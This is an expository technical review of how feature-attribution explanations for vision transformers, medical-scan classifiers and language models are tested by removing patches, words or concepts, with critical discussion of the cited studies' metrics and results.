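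Another experiment raises doubts about what the scores measure. Schinagl and colleagues took an explainer trained for one transformer, ViT-B/32, and used its heatmaps to explain another, ViT-B/16. The combined score was 0.650, lower than the 0.715 for an explainer trained for ViT-B/16 but higher than the 0.624 that MDA reached when optimising for ViT-B/16 itself. They think such transfer is plausible because networks that classify correctly tend to rely on similar parts of the object. The result would also make sense if the scores mostly measure how well a heatmap locates the object, regardless of the model being explained.

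Trędowicz and colleagues searched for small image regions that preserve the output of a transformer and of a convolutional network. Repeated searches on the same network gave regions with an overlap between 0.52 and 0.62, where 1 means identical, but the overlap between the two networks' regions was below 0.15. The insertion and deletion scores were still similar for both networks. Very different explanations can therefore score well, and a good score may not show that a heatmap describes the wrong network.

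A planted shortcut can be used to check an explanation without removal curves, because the experimenter knows in advance what the network uses. Schinagl and colleagues added a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses and trained ViT-B/16 further on the altered data. The altered network then classified all sunglasses images with the circle correctly. Their explainer, trained on the original network, at first highlighted the usual features of the class and missed the circle. As they adjusted the explainer to the altered network over five steps, its heatmap moved towards the circle. They show this on example images but don't report how often the adjustment succeeds.

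## Removing patches from images read by a vision transformer

An experimenter can remove a patch from an image read by a vision transformer (ViT) without putting anything in its place. A convolutional network needs a value at every position because it slides small filters across an unbroken grid of pixels. A ViT typically cuts a 224 by 224 photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and turns each of the 196 patches into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. In every layer, a step called attention passes information between tokens. The model classifies the image from an extra class token, which gathers information from the whole image. Attention works on any number of tokens, so the experimenter can remove a patch by leaving out its token.

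### Dropping a patch or hiding it

To drop a patch, the experimenter deletes its token after the model has added the position information and before the first attention layer. Attention masking instead leaves the token in the sequence but prevents the other tokens from reading it. Attention gives each token a score s and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

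In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) hide a patch by setting its attention score to a large negative number in every layer, which makes its attention weight practically zero. The other operations in a standard ViT process each token separately, so masking a patch in all layers has the same effect on the class token as dropping it.

Masking a patch's attention score has a different effect from setting its attention weight to zero after the softmax. Suppose three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Masking the first patch's score raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Setting the first patch's weight to zero leaves the other two at 0.3 and 0.2, so the layer passes on a weaker signal than usual.

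Some experimenters replace the token with a zero vector, but this is still a fill, because the other tokens still attend to it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over three removal methods: shortening the sequence, masking attention, and inserting a mask token or a zero vector. This averaging hides any disagreement between the methods. Patches also suit keep tests. For example, *VISION DIFFMASK* (2023) trains a module to find the smallest set of patches that preserves the model's output distribution.

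### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues showed why it is attractive to remove patches without filling the gaps in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They removed 16 by 16 patches from 10,000 ImageNet validation images, blacking them out for a ResNet-50 and dropping the corresponding tokens for a small transformer, ViT-S. As the number of black squares grew, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, meaning that the model responds to the pattern of the holes instead of to what remains of the image.

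Removing patches often changed the ResNet's prediction, even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. ViT-S kept its predictions after more patches were removed, and when they changed, it was usually to a related class.

The bias also affected explanations from LIME, an attribution method that switches random sets of patches off and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, the top patches for different colours agreed only slightly more than random selections did. For ViT-S, dropping tokens left no fill colour to vary, so the explanations always agreed.

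A remove test gave more informative results. It removed the patches ranked highest by each of four explanations: the model's own, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, predictions changed at about the same rate whichever explanation was used. On ViT-S, they changed fastest with the model's own explanation, followed by the one from the differently seeded copy, so the test could distinguish an explanation of this model from an explanation of another. LIME had some advantage, though, because it had computed its attributions by dropping tokens, the same operation the test used.

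The main comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method, so it can't show which one reduced the bias. An additional experiment blacked out patches for ViT-S as well. ViT-S still showed much less bias than the ResNet, so part of the improvement comes from the transformer itself. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further.

Jain and colleagues also retrained both models with half the patches missing. This made the ResNet much more stable but barely changed ViT-S, so they concluded that transformers don't need retraining. Covert and colleagues found less favourable results with a larger ViT, tested on photographs and on X-rays of bones and joints. Most removal methods worked well with less than 25% of patches missing. Beyond that, the predictions of models without further training moved steadily away from the originals, even with attention masking.

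Jain and colleagues mainly counted changes in the top class, while Covert and colleagues compared the whole probability distribution. The top class's probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.6 without another class overtaking it, and deletion curves record such falls.

Covert and colleagues corrected the drift by fine-tuning a copy of the model on images with random patches missing, training it to match the original's predictions on the full images. After this training, hiding patches from attention and setting their pixels to zero worked about equally well. Ideally, the copy outputs the original model's average prediction over all images that share the visible patches. Its output can therefore reflect evidence in the removed patches if the visible patches imply it, as with inpainting. The copy is also a different model from the one being explained, as is a network retrained for ROAR.

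### Four removals in breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares attention masking with three fills on medical scans. The model divides a three-dimensional MRI scan into slices, extracts features from each slice with a pretrained ViT, and combines the slices with a second transformer. It classifies a breast as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The data were 1,022 single-breast scans from the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge. The model's accuracy on the 116 scans held out for testing was 57%.

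The researchers tested seven explanation methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use only attention weights, so they give an image the same heatmap for every class. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout, GMAR, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also use gradients, which makes their heatmaps specific to a class. In the deletion test, the researchers removed patches in steps of 5%, and a lower area under the curve is better.

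They removed patches in four ways. The scans were z-score normalised, meaning that intensities were expressed as standard deviations from the mean, so the "black" fill was z = −10 and the "white" fill was z = 10. The third method filled patches with the image's own minimum intensity, and the fourth used attention masking.

| Explanation | Black | White | Image minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
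| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (L1 version) | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 or 0.445 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The table supports a narrower claim than Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the removal method. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout always rank in the top two. They swap places when patches are blacked out and tie under attention masking, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap throughout. GMAR's rank under attention masking is unclear because the paper gives two values for the same test. If the correct value is 0.445, GMAR would replace HiResCAM in last place.

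The way patches were removed had a much larger effect on how well the test separated any explanation from a random order. The gap between the random order and the best method was 0.009 with black fill, 0.077 with white, 0.153 with the image minimum and 0.176 with attention masking. With black fill, HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the weak separation under fixed fills to out-of-distribution inputs.

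The areas for the black fill are also all close to one third. The study gives its three classes equal weight, so a model that returned the same probabilities for every scan would score exactly one third. This suggests that the black fill almost immediately stopped the model from distinguishing scans, whichever patches were removed first. The curves for a single explanation method, Grad-CAM, also differed visibly in shape across the four removal methods.

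The area over the first 30% of removals gives more weight to the patches that an explanation ranks highest. The study reports it only for attention masking. Gradient Attention Rollout, which tied with Grad-CAM over the full curve, had a small lead here (0.110 against 0.117), but their intervals again overlapped. A random order scored 0.173. In the insertion test, Grad-CAM led over both the full curve (0.637 against 0.621) and the first 30% (0.172 against 0.167). HiResCAM was close behind over the first 30% of insertions, at 0.165, despite its poor deletion score.

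Grad-CAM's success contrasts with its result in the ImageNet comparison by Schinagl and colleagues, where it ranked last with all three fills. A ranking from one model and dataset may not hold for another, regardless of how patches are removed.

The two leading methods did better partly because their heatmaps were specific to the class being explained. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based heatmap over the three classes, the deletion area worsened from 0.336 to 0.475 for Grad-CAM and from 0.336 to 0.409 for Gradient Attention Rollout. Last-layer Attention, which uses no class information, scored 0.407. The researchers therefore recommend comparing class-specific methods separately from class-agnostic ones. They also recommend attention masking for transformers, and testing heatmaps quantitatively before clinicians interpret them.

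### Black has no fixed meaning in a scan

Z-score normalisation replaces an intensity v with z = (v − mean) / standard deviation. An intensity of 0 becomes z = −2 in a scan with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, and z = −4 in a scan with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25. A fill of z = −10 would correspond to intensities of −800 and −150 in these scans, which cannot occur in an image whose intensities start at 0. The "black" and "white" fills in the MRI study were both outside the range of the test scans.

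The same problem arises with photographs. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) warns that black can be an outlier after normalisation and may draw a ViT's attention to the edges of the blacked-out area. The paper therefore fills patches with the image's average colour. In examples from *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024), heatmaps computed on partly masked images highlight the masked pixels.

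Filling a patch with the image's own minimum intensity avoids impossible values, but a dark region can itself be evidence. In breast MRI with a contrast agent, many malignant lesions appear bright because they take up the agent. Painting such a lesion dark removes the sign of malignancy and also makes the tissue look as if it took up no agent, so the probability of "malignant" could fall for either reason. In a chest X-ray, a dark area without lung markings can indicate a collapsed lung, so a dark fill could create a false sign of one. Attention masking avoids this problem because it adds no intensity.

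### What attention masking leaves behind

Attention masking fully removes a patch's content from the model's computations if the mask applies from the first attention layer onwards. Some information about the removal remains, although Poolpol and colleagues describe the patch as fully removed.

The surviving tokens keep their original positions, so the shape of the gap can still reveal the class, as the outline of a filled hole can. Covert and colleagues found signs of this when they retrained classifiers on images without their most important patches. Several competing methods appeared to identify important patches better than theirs, but when they retrained without position information, their method caused the fastest loss of accuracy when few patches were removed. This shows that a retrained model can use the gaps, but not that an unchanged model does.

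Removing patches also reduces the number of tokens. If a token spreads its attention evenly over 196 patches, each patch gets a weight of 1/196. With 49 patches left, each gets 1/49, four times as much. A model trained only on complete images has never processed so few patches, so heavy masking can produce unfamiliar activations even when all the remaining pixels are natural.

In a three-dimensional scan, a lesion usually extends across several slices, so masking it in one slice leaves it visible in the next until the patches there come up in the ranking and are masked too.

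Information from a removed patch can also remain if masking starts late. Attention in the first layer copies information from each patch into other tokens, including the class token, and hiding the original token in the sixth layer doesn't remove those copies.

### Removing a cue after the model has used it

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how long a cue can still be removed from its original location. They used two datasets with built-in shortcuts. In the Waterbirds training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In UrbanCars, both the background and an additional object usually match the type of car. They paired each image with a version without the cue, such as the same bird on the opposite background, and kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the predicted class's score by at least 0.5.

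They then ran the classifier on both images. After a chosen layer, they replaced the tokens at the cue's location with the corresponding tokens from the partner's run, left all other tokens alone, and let the model finish. This is not attention masking, but it also removes a cue from its own location partway through the computation. The result is

W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − partner's score).

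If the score is 8 with the cue and 5 without it, a replacement that lowers the score to 5.3 undoes 90% of the cue's effect, so W = 0.9. One that lowers it only to 7.7 has W = 0.1. Wang and Lu say a cue has locked in once W stays at or below 0.20 for three consecutive layers.

On the transformer ViT-B/16, lock-in occurred in 93.1% of the Waterbirds pairs and 89.4% of the UrbanCars pairs. The median onset was at 57% of the network's depth for Waterbirds and 62% for UrbanCars, or around the seventh of its twelve blocks. Results were similar on a ResNet-50, where lock-in occurred in 90.8% of the Waterbirds pairs and 86.2% of the UrbanCars pairs. Convolutional networks also spread local information as their layers get deeper.

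Some of the transformer's lock-in follows from the experimental design. Wang and Lu never replace the class token, and a standard ViT-B/16 classifies from that token alone, so replacing image tokens after the final block can't change the output. The more informative finding is how early in the network replacing image tokens loses its effect on the output.

The checks suggest that the timing isn't an artefact of one edit. Replacing random regions of the same size, or using another background of the same type, didn't reproduce the pattern. Enlarging the replaced region delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it. Across 2,312 pairs, the onset depths under two ways of choosing the new background had a rank correlation of 0.79, although the median difference was 11% of the network's depth.

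They also trained a module to reconstruct the cue-free tokens. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/16, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 95.0% when they corrected at the best layer before lock-in and 86.4% at the best layer after it. They chose these layers using the correct answers, so the figures show the difference across the lock-in boundary, not the accuracy to expect from a usable method.

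A test of an explanation should mask patches before the first attention layer mixes them. If a remove test masks them later, the output may hardly change even though the model relied on the removed patch, so a correct explanation can fail. If a keep test masks them later, information already copied from the hidden patches can preserve the output, so an explanation that left out important patches can pass.

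## Removing words from text

Words can be dropped from a text much as patches can be dropped from an image transformer's input. But because words depend heavily on their neighbours, removing one can break the grammar or change what the remaining words mean. Either may change the output even if the model made little use of the missing word.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most tests of text explanations use two scores from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). This benchmark has seven datasets, including film reviews, fact checks and reports of clinical trials, in which people marked the snippets that support the correct label. DeYoung and colleagues compare a model's explanations with these snippets only to measure plausibility, meaning how sensible the explanations look to people.

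To measure faithfulness, they compare probabilities. If p is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text, then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(important words removed)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(important words only).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a classifier gives "The film is warm and funny from start to finish" a probability of 0.90 for "positive", and an explanation marks "warm" and "funny". Without those two words the probability falls to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. With only those two words the probability is 0.85, so sufficiency is only 0.05.

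Sufficiency can also be negative. Suppose a classifier gives "The cast is superb but the film is too long" a probability of 0.70 for "positive", and gives the word "superb" alone 0.95. The sufficiency of "superb" is then 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25. Because lower is better, "superb" scores better than an explanation that reproduces the original output exactly. It would fail Agarwal's keep test, which uses the absolute difference, at any tolerance below 0.25.

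*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages each score over four explanation sizes to avoid choosing just one. It keeps 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens for sufficiency, and removes the same shares for comprehensiveness. In a 20-token text, these are 1, 2, 4 and 10 tokens.

The word "sufficiency" doesn't settle which direction is good. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, records a 1 if the kept words preserve the predicted class, however much its probability falls, and a 0 if they don't, so a higher score is better. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, also use a keep score for which higher is better:

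(p(important words only) − p(empty text)) / (p(full text) − p(empty text)).

If the empty text gets 0.50 in the example with "warm" and "funny", this comes to 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. The same explanation therefore scores 0.05, 1 or 0.875, depending on which paper's formula is used. The direction can also be inconsistent within one paper. Hase and colleagues explain that lower sufficiency is better, but their printed formula for the best explanation maximises sufficiency.

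### Five ways to remove a word

Take the sentence "The dull script ruins a good cast", and suppose the experimenter wants to remove "ruins".

| Removal | What the model receives | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | "The dull script a good cast" | The grammar breaks, and every later word moves forward one position |
| Insert a special token | A mask token or unknown-word token in place of "ruins" | A classifier may never have met this token in fine-tuning |
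| Insert a zero vector | A vector of zeros in place of the one for "ruins" | No real word has this vector, and the other words still attend to it |
| Hide the token from attention | The other six words in their original positions | The positions jump from 3 to 5 |
| Sample another word | For example, "The dull script wastes a good cast" | The new word may restore the old evidence or bring in new evidence |

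Some experimenters replace removed words with padding tokens, the filler that makes the texts in a batch equally long. The attention mask normally hides padding from the model. If the experimenter doesn't update the mask to cover the replaced words, the model processes the padding as another unfamiliar token.

When a removed word is replaced with a single sampled word, the result depends on which word is drawn, so some researchers average the model's output over many candidates, weighted by how likely a language model considers each one. This reduces the effect of any one word but can leave much of the evidence in place. In "The dull script ___ a good cast", most of the likely verbs are negative. If negative verbs have 80% of the weight and give "negative" a probability of 0.95, while the rest give it 0.60, the average is 0.88. The remove test would then find almost no effect even if the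 classifier had relied on "ruins". Inpainting snow behind a husky fails in the same way, because it puts back the evidence that the test was meant to remove.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words on six text classification datasets: deleting them, replacing them with special tokens, replacing them with zero vectors, masking attention to them, and averaging over sampled words. Some methods produced inputs that were more unfamiliar to the model than others, but changing how they trained the model reduced this problem far more than changing the removal method.

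### Negation and the arrangement of the kept words

A keep test can create a phrase that the original text never contained. Suppose a classifier labels "The plot is not bad and the cast is good" as positive, and an explanation marks "not" and "good" as important. Both words supported the prediction, since "not" negates "bad" and "good" is praise. But if the experimenter deletes everything else, the input becomes "not good", which the classifier will probably label negative. Mask tokens or attention masking would keep the two words apart, although the classifier might still treat "not" as negating "good".

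The remove test has a related problem. Removing "not" from "The plot is not bad" leaves "The plot is bad", so the score shows that "not" matters, but it doesn't show that "not" matters only because of "bad". An explanation that gives each token its own attribution cannot express that dependence.

Some explanations therefore mark pairs of tokens, or of longer phrases called spans. Sun studied such explanations for tasks where a model compares two texts, such as a claim and its evidence. Each pair takes one token or span from each text. For the premise "A man plays a guitar on stage" and the hypothesis "A person performs music", the top token might be "guitar", the top token pair "guitar" and "music", and the top span pair "plays a guitar" and "performs music".

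These explanations contain one, two and five words. If the experimenter removed the top item of each kind, the span pair would have an advantage in both tests because it covers more of the text. Sun's framework, first released as a preprint in 2024, uses the same number of tokens for all three. It counts the distinct tokens in the top k span pairs, then takes enough single tokens or token pairs to reach that number. In the example, the span pair is compared with the five highest-ranked tokens and with enough token pairs to cover five tokens.

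Sun tested two small language models, BERT-base and BART-base, on two datasets, one of premises and hypotheses and the other of claims and evidence. She used three attribution methods, which made 12 comparisons. She removed tokens by replacing them with mask tokens. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in 7 of the 12 comparisons and token pairs in the other 5. Span pairs had the best sufficiency in 7 comparisons and single tokens in 3.

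Sun attributes this pattern to the extra words in a span, such as "a" in "plays a guitar". Removing these words adds little, but keeping them helps the phrase stay readable when the rest of the text is gone. An equal budget therefore controls for the number of tokens but not their arrangement. The random baseline drew tokens rather than phrases, so it doesn't show how well an arbitrary readable phrase would do on the keep test. On the claims and evidence, both kinds of pair had trouble beating even that baseline on sufficiency.

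### Why unfamiliar text distorts an explanation

The usual objection to removing words is that the output may drop because evidence was lost or because the input is unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues consider this objection too weak. They argue that for an existing model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. Asking how the model would have reacted if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a differently trained model.

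Hase and colleagues argue that when people are told a word was important, they assume this reflects something the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike the training data, however, the output also depends on chance factors such as the network's random initial parameters. The researchers call the resulting explanations socially misaligned, meaning that they convey a different kind of information from what people think they convey.

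They illustrate this with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Replacing the only word with a mask token always leaves just the mask token, an input that never occurred in training. Suppose two such classifiers agree on every word in the dictionary and both give "good" a probability of 0.95 for "positive". If one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90, the importance of "good" is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second. This difference comes entirely from their outputs for the mask token, which no training example shaped.

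As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the model on incomplete texts. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Choosing tokens at random takes much less computation than producing real explanations, which can require thousands of model runs per text. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across the six datasets, but the models became much more stable when words were missing.

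The remedy produces a different model, as Basu and Chakraborty's reply to the usual objection implies. This matters a great deal if the aim is to explain a model already in use, but little if people will use the retrained model, since the test then examines that model's own decisions. F-Fidelity, a 2025 method that Basu and Chakraborty compare with their own, fine-tunes a model on perturbed inputs and then tests explanations on the fine-tuned version. A good result on that version might not carry over to the original, as with the fine-tuned copies of image transformers and the networks retrained for ROAR.

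As with the image transformers, the retrained model's output for a fragment also depends on the text that usually surrounds that fragment. The model learns to give "good" roughly the average label of the texts that contain it, even when the fragment comes from "The film is not good".

Hase and colleagues also searched directly for the sets of words with the best scores. With equal computing budgets, the only method that consistently beat trying random sets and keeping the best was a search that improves several candidate sets in parallel. LIME and Integrated Gradients did not. Good scores are weak evidence for a set found by searching for good scores, just as they are for an image explainer trained on deletion and insertion.

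### Masks and models that predict the next token

Mask tokens suit BERT and similar models because these models are pretrained to fill in masked words from the context on both sides. Fine-tuning as a classifier usually involves only complete texts, so masks may still disturb the classifier, but the model has at least learned in pretraining that a mask stands for a missing word. GPT-2 and most current language models instead learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Their training contains no masks, so a mask token is an unfamiliar symbol that doesn't mark a missing word.

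In 2024, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, proposed replacing important words with fluent text that a second language model, the editor, writes for the purpose. They trained the editor on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, giving it the correct label and asking it to restore the original. The test then has four steps:

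1. Run the classifier on a text and note its predicted label and the runner-up.
2. Mask the 10% of tokens that, according to the attribution method, did most to favour the predicted label over the runner-up.
3. Give the masked text and the runner-up label to the editor, which fills the gaps.
4. Run the classifier on the new text. If the label hasn't flipped, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

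An attribution method scores well if the editor needs to change few tokens. The classifier never receives masked text because the editor fills every gap.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested how natural the new texts were for the classifier by measuring the probability it assigned to them. They took 200 of the short film-review excerpts in SST-2 and set a cut-off for improbability that only 1% of the originals exceeded. The table gives the share of altered sentences above the cut-off for Gemma-2b-instruct, a general-purpose model with no fine-tuning on the task. The ranges cover three attribution methods and, for generated text, three editors.

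| Replacement | Altered sentences above the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Generated text | 1.3% to 10.9% |
| Deletion | 19.9% to 81.4% |
| Attention masking | 62.6% to 80.9% |
| Mask token | 93.3% to 98.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 97.3% to 99.8% |

For a Gemma-2b model that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh fine-tuned on SST-2, the share was at most 2.3% with every replacement. They conclude that fine-tuned models tolerate altered text well. But with mask tokens the share was between 0.0% and 0.5%, lower than for the original texts. They cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning erodes a model's general knowledge of language, so the measure may have stopped detecting strange text.

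The choice of replacement also affected how the attribution methods ranked. For the instruct model, the rankings from the three editors agreed closely, while those from the other replacements agreed with few other rankings. For the fine-tuned model, all the rankings were similar.

The attributions performed modestly in absolute terms. On SST-2 with the smallest editor, the best method for the fine-tuned model needed to change 33.4% of the tokens on average, compared with 44.6% for a random choice. For the instruct model, the figures were 40.8% and 44.8%. On AG News, a dataset of news topics, no method consistently beat a random choice for the instruct model.

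An editor that writes fluent replacement text adds evidence for the opposite label instead of only removing evidence. Suppose an attribution method wrongly marks "from start to finish" as important in "A charming film from start to finish". The editor could write "A charming film until its dreadful ending" and flip the label, even though the original words had no influence on it. The score therefore partly measures where a text has room for contrary evidence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier.

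### Comparing an explanation with random words

A raw sufficiency score doesn't show whether other words would have done just as well, so Basu and Chakraborty compare every explanation with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. They keep the explanation's top 20% of tokens, remove the rest, and compute the rescaled keep score given earlier, then do the same for each random set. An explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, and 50% is chance. They don't run a remove test, so their results concern only sufficiency.

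Deletion drops words from the sequence. Retrieval infill replaces them with passages from other texts in the same dataset, after filtering out words that reveal the label. The infilled text looks more natural than a few isolated words, but it can still add some sentiment. In one example, attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive" in a positive film review. Their win rate is 92% when the other words are deleted, and 44% when the infill surrounds them with words such as "slow" and "familiar".

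The main experiments cover seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek. The English data are SST-2, the longer IMDB film reviews, AG News and e-SNLI, which consists of premises and hypotheses. Basu and Chakraborty used 500 examples from each and took attributions from the models' attention weights and gradients.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had a win rate below 50%. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which is half of all the gradient results. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations anti-faithful, meaning worse than random, but nine of them lie between 45% and 50%, and only two are below 40%, the threshold for "anti-faithful" in the paper's colour coding. A safer conclusion is that about a third of the combinations did no better than chance.

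The win rate is also slightly biased against explanations of short texts, because a tie counts as a loss. In a text of five tokens, the top 20% is a single token, and a randomly chosen token is the same one a fifth of the time. An attribution method that chose at random would win only about 40% of its comparisons on such a text, and about 49% on a text of ten tokens.

Attention attributions gave the following win rates in some of the combinations.

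| Model and dataset | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Mistral, AG News | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| LFM2, IMDB | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |

Of the 28 English attention results, only the top three rows crossed a 50% win rate when the removal method changed, and the change for LFM2 was trivial. The gap for Llama 3.2 was large enough to change which attribution method looked better on e-SNLI. Attention narrowly beat gradients with deletion, by 86.4% to 83.7%, but gradients won with infill, by 83.4% to 42.6%.

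Such large gaps were rare. On the three short-text datasets, deletion gave the higher win rate in two thirds of the attention results, with a median difference of 1.7 percentage points. On IMDB, infill gave the higher rate for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little that resembles a review. In tests on French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic, the win rate crossed 50% in five of 39 comparisons. The largest such shift was for Llama 3.1 on Arabic, from 63.4% to 44.8%.

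Basu and Chakraborty reason that the comparison with random words cancels the effects of unfamiliar text, since the same removal method damages both inputs. The effects cancel only if the damage is equal. When an explanation marks neighbouring words, deleting the rest leaves a readable phrase, while a random set usually leaves scattered words. If the comparison cancelled all such effects, the two removal methods would also agree more closely than they did for Llama 3.2.

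Masking failed badly in a small test with GPT-2 on 100 examples from SST-2. Attention had a win rate of 59.8% when words were deleted, but only 12.9% when they were replaced with unknown-word tokens and 13.4% when they were replaced with padding. This fits the view that masks don't suit models that predict the next token. Basu and Chakraborty left masks out of their main experiments with such models.

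Other choices affected the results at least as much as the method of removing words. For GPT-2 on SST-2, attention's win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five wordings of the prompt, while switching from deletion to infill changed it by only 8.2 points. On German texts, gradients beat attention for GPT-2 by 54.5% to 47.2% when the explanation kept 10% of the tokens, but lost by 42.0% to 66.6% when it kept half of them. The paper's main results also report a 15.8% win rate for attention with GPT-2 on French, which is hard to reconcile with its test of explanation sizes, where no French win rate is below 47%.

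For BERT, the paper also reports the share of individual explanations that were significantly better than random. This share was 0% in 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and attribution method, but many of those combinations may still include a few good explanations, because the test cannot detect a small number of them. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. After correcting for 500 examples with the method the paper names, at its chosen level of 0.10, a result is significant only if at least 50 examples reach that minimum. The reported share must therefore be either 0% or at least 10%, and the three nonzero values are 11.4%, 33.2% and 57.4%.

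Win rates on e-SNLI had almost no correlation with how well the marked words matched those that people had marked (below 0.04 for all three models tested). This supports measuring agreement with people separately from faithfulness, as *ERASER* does.

### Partial removal and whole answers

Removing or keeping whole tokens treats all the selected tokens as equally important. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) uses soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which erase or keep a random part of each token's vector in proportion to its attribution. Soft comprehensiveness erases much more of the vector for a word with an attribution of 0.8 than for one with 0.2, and soft sufficiency keeps much more of it. The scores therefore depend on the sizes of the attributions as well as their ranking.

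They tested ten attribution methods on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They added the two soft scores and reported the logarithm of the ratio to a random baseline, so a negative value means worse than random. On prompts that ask the model to complete a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, two methods based on attention weights scored below zero for four of the six models. Their own method averaged 1.81, and the next best averaged 0.59.

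That lead may be partly due to the test, which disturbs the same token vectors that the method adds noise to when measuring importance. Several of the competing methods work differently. BlurIG may have a similar advantage in image tests that use blur. In the results for another task, eight of the nine competing methods have the same scores, to four decimal places, on both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, which suggests a copying error.

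Ghasemi Madani and colleagues add a keep test that uses a different model as the judge. They give the top 50% of the words to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and ask it to complete the sentence. This tests whether the words are enough for a capable model, which may not be the case for the model under study. The judge may recall the fact from a few hints that the smaller model never used.

A language model that writes a whole answer gives no single class probability to compare. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, run a keep test on complete answers from Gemma 3, Mistral and GPT-4o mini. They keep the highest-ranked words of a prompt, replace the others with an ellipsis, and let the model answer again. A separate network turns the original and new answers into vectors, and the similarity of the vectors is the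 score. A reworded answer with the same meaning can score well, but so might one that stays on topic and contradicts the original.

When calculating the attributions themselves, the method replaces words instead of deleting them, because prompts with missing words can produce erratic answers. One version asks GPT-4o mini for a neutral word that fits the sentence, and another uses an antonym. An antonym keeps the grammar intact, but replacing "safe" with "dangerous" adds opposing evidence as well as removing the original, much like multiplying an activation by −2 instead of by zero.

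Amara and colleagues justify using the ellipsis in the keep test by citing earlier work that found no significant difference between deleting words, replacing them with default tokens and replacing them with random words. The results in *ICE* don't completely contradict this. A median difference of 1.7 points is small, and an average over many texts and models could easily hide a case like Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the explanation looked excellent or worse than random depending on the removal method.

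## Deleting and keeping concepts in an image classifier

A concept explanation might be that a classifier recognised a zebra mainly by its stripes and partly by the surrounding grass. The experimenter has to define a concept such as stripes before removing it, because it isn't a fixed set of pixels or tokens. Many tests use concepts that an algorithm extracts from the classifier's activations. The experimenter then removes a concept either from the photograph or from the activations.

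### Extracting the concepts

ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from photographs of one class. It cuts each photograph into segments at several scales, runs the segments through the classifier, and clusters them by their activations. One cluster might contain pieces of striped hide and another pieces of dry grass. Each cluster counts as a concept, which people can name by looking at its segments.

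Several later methods use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They split the classifier into an encoder, which turns an image into activations, and a head, which turns the activations into class scores. The encoder produces p activations for each of n image crops, which form an n × p matrix A. NMF approximates this matrix as

A ≈ UWᵀ,

where U and W contain no negative numbers. Each of the r columns of W is the direction of one concept. Each row of U states how much of every concept one crop contains. If a crop has a coefficient of 3 for stripes and 1 for grass, its approximate activation is three times the stripe direction plus the grass direction.

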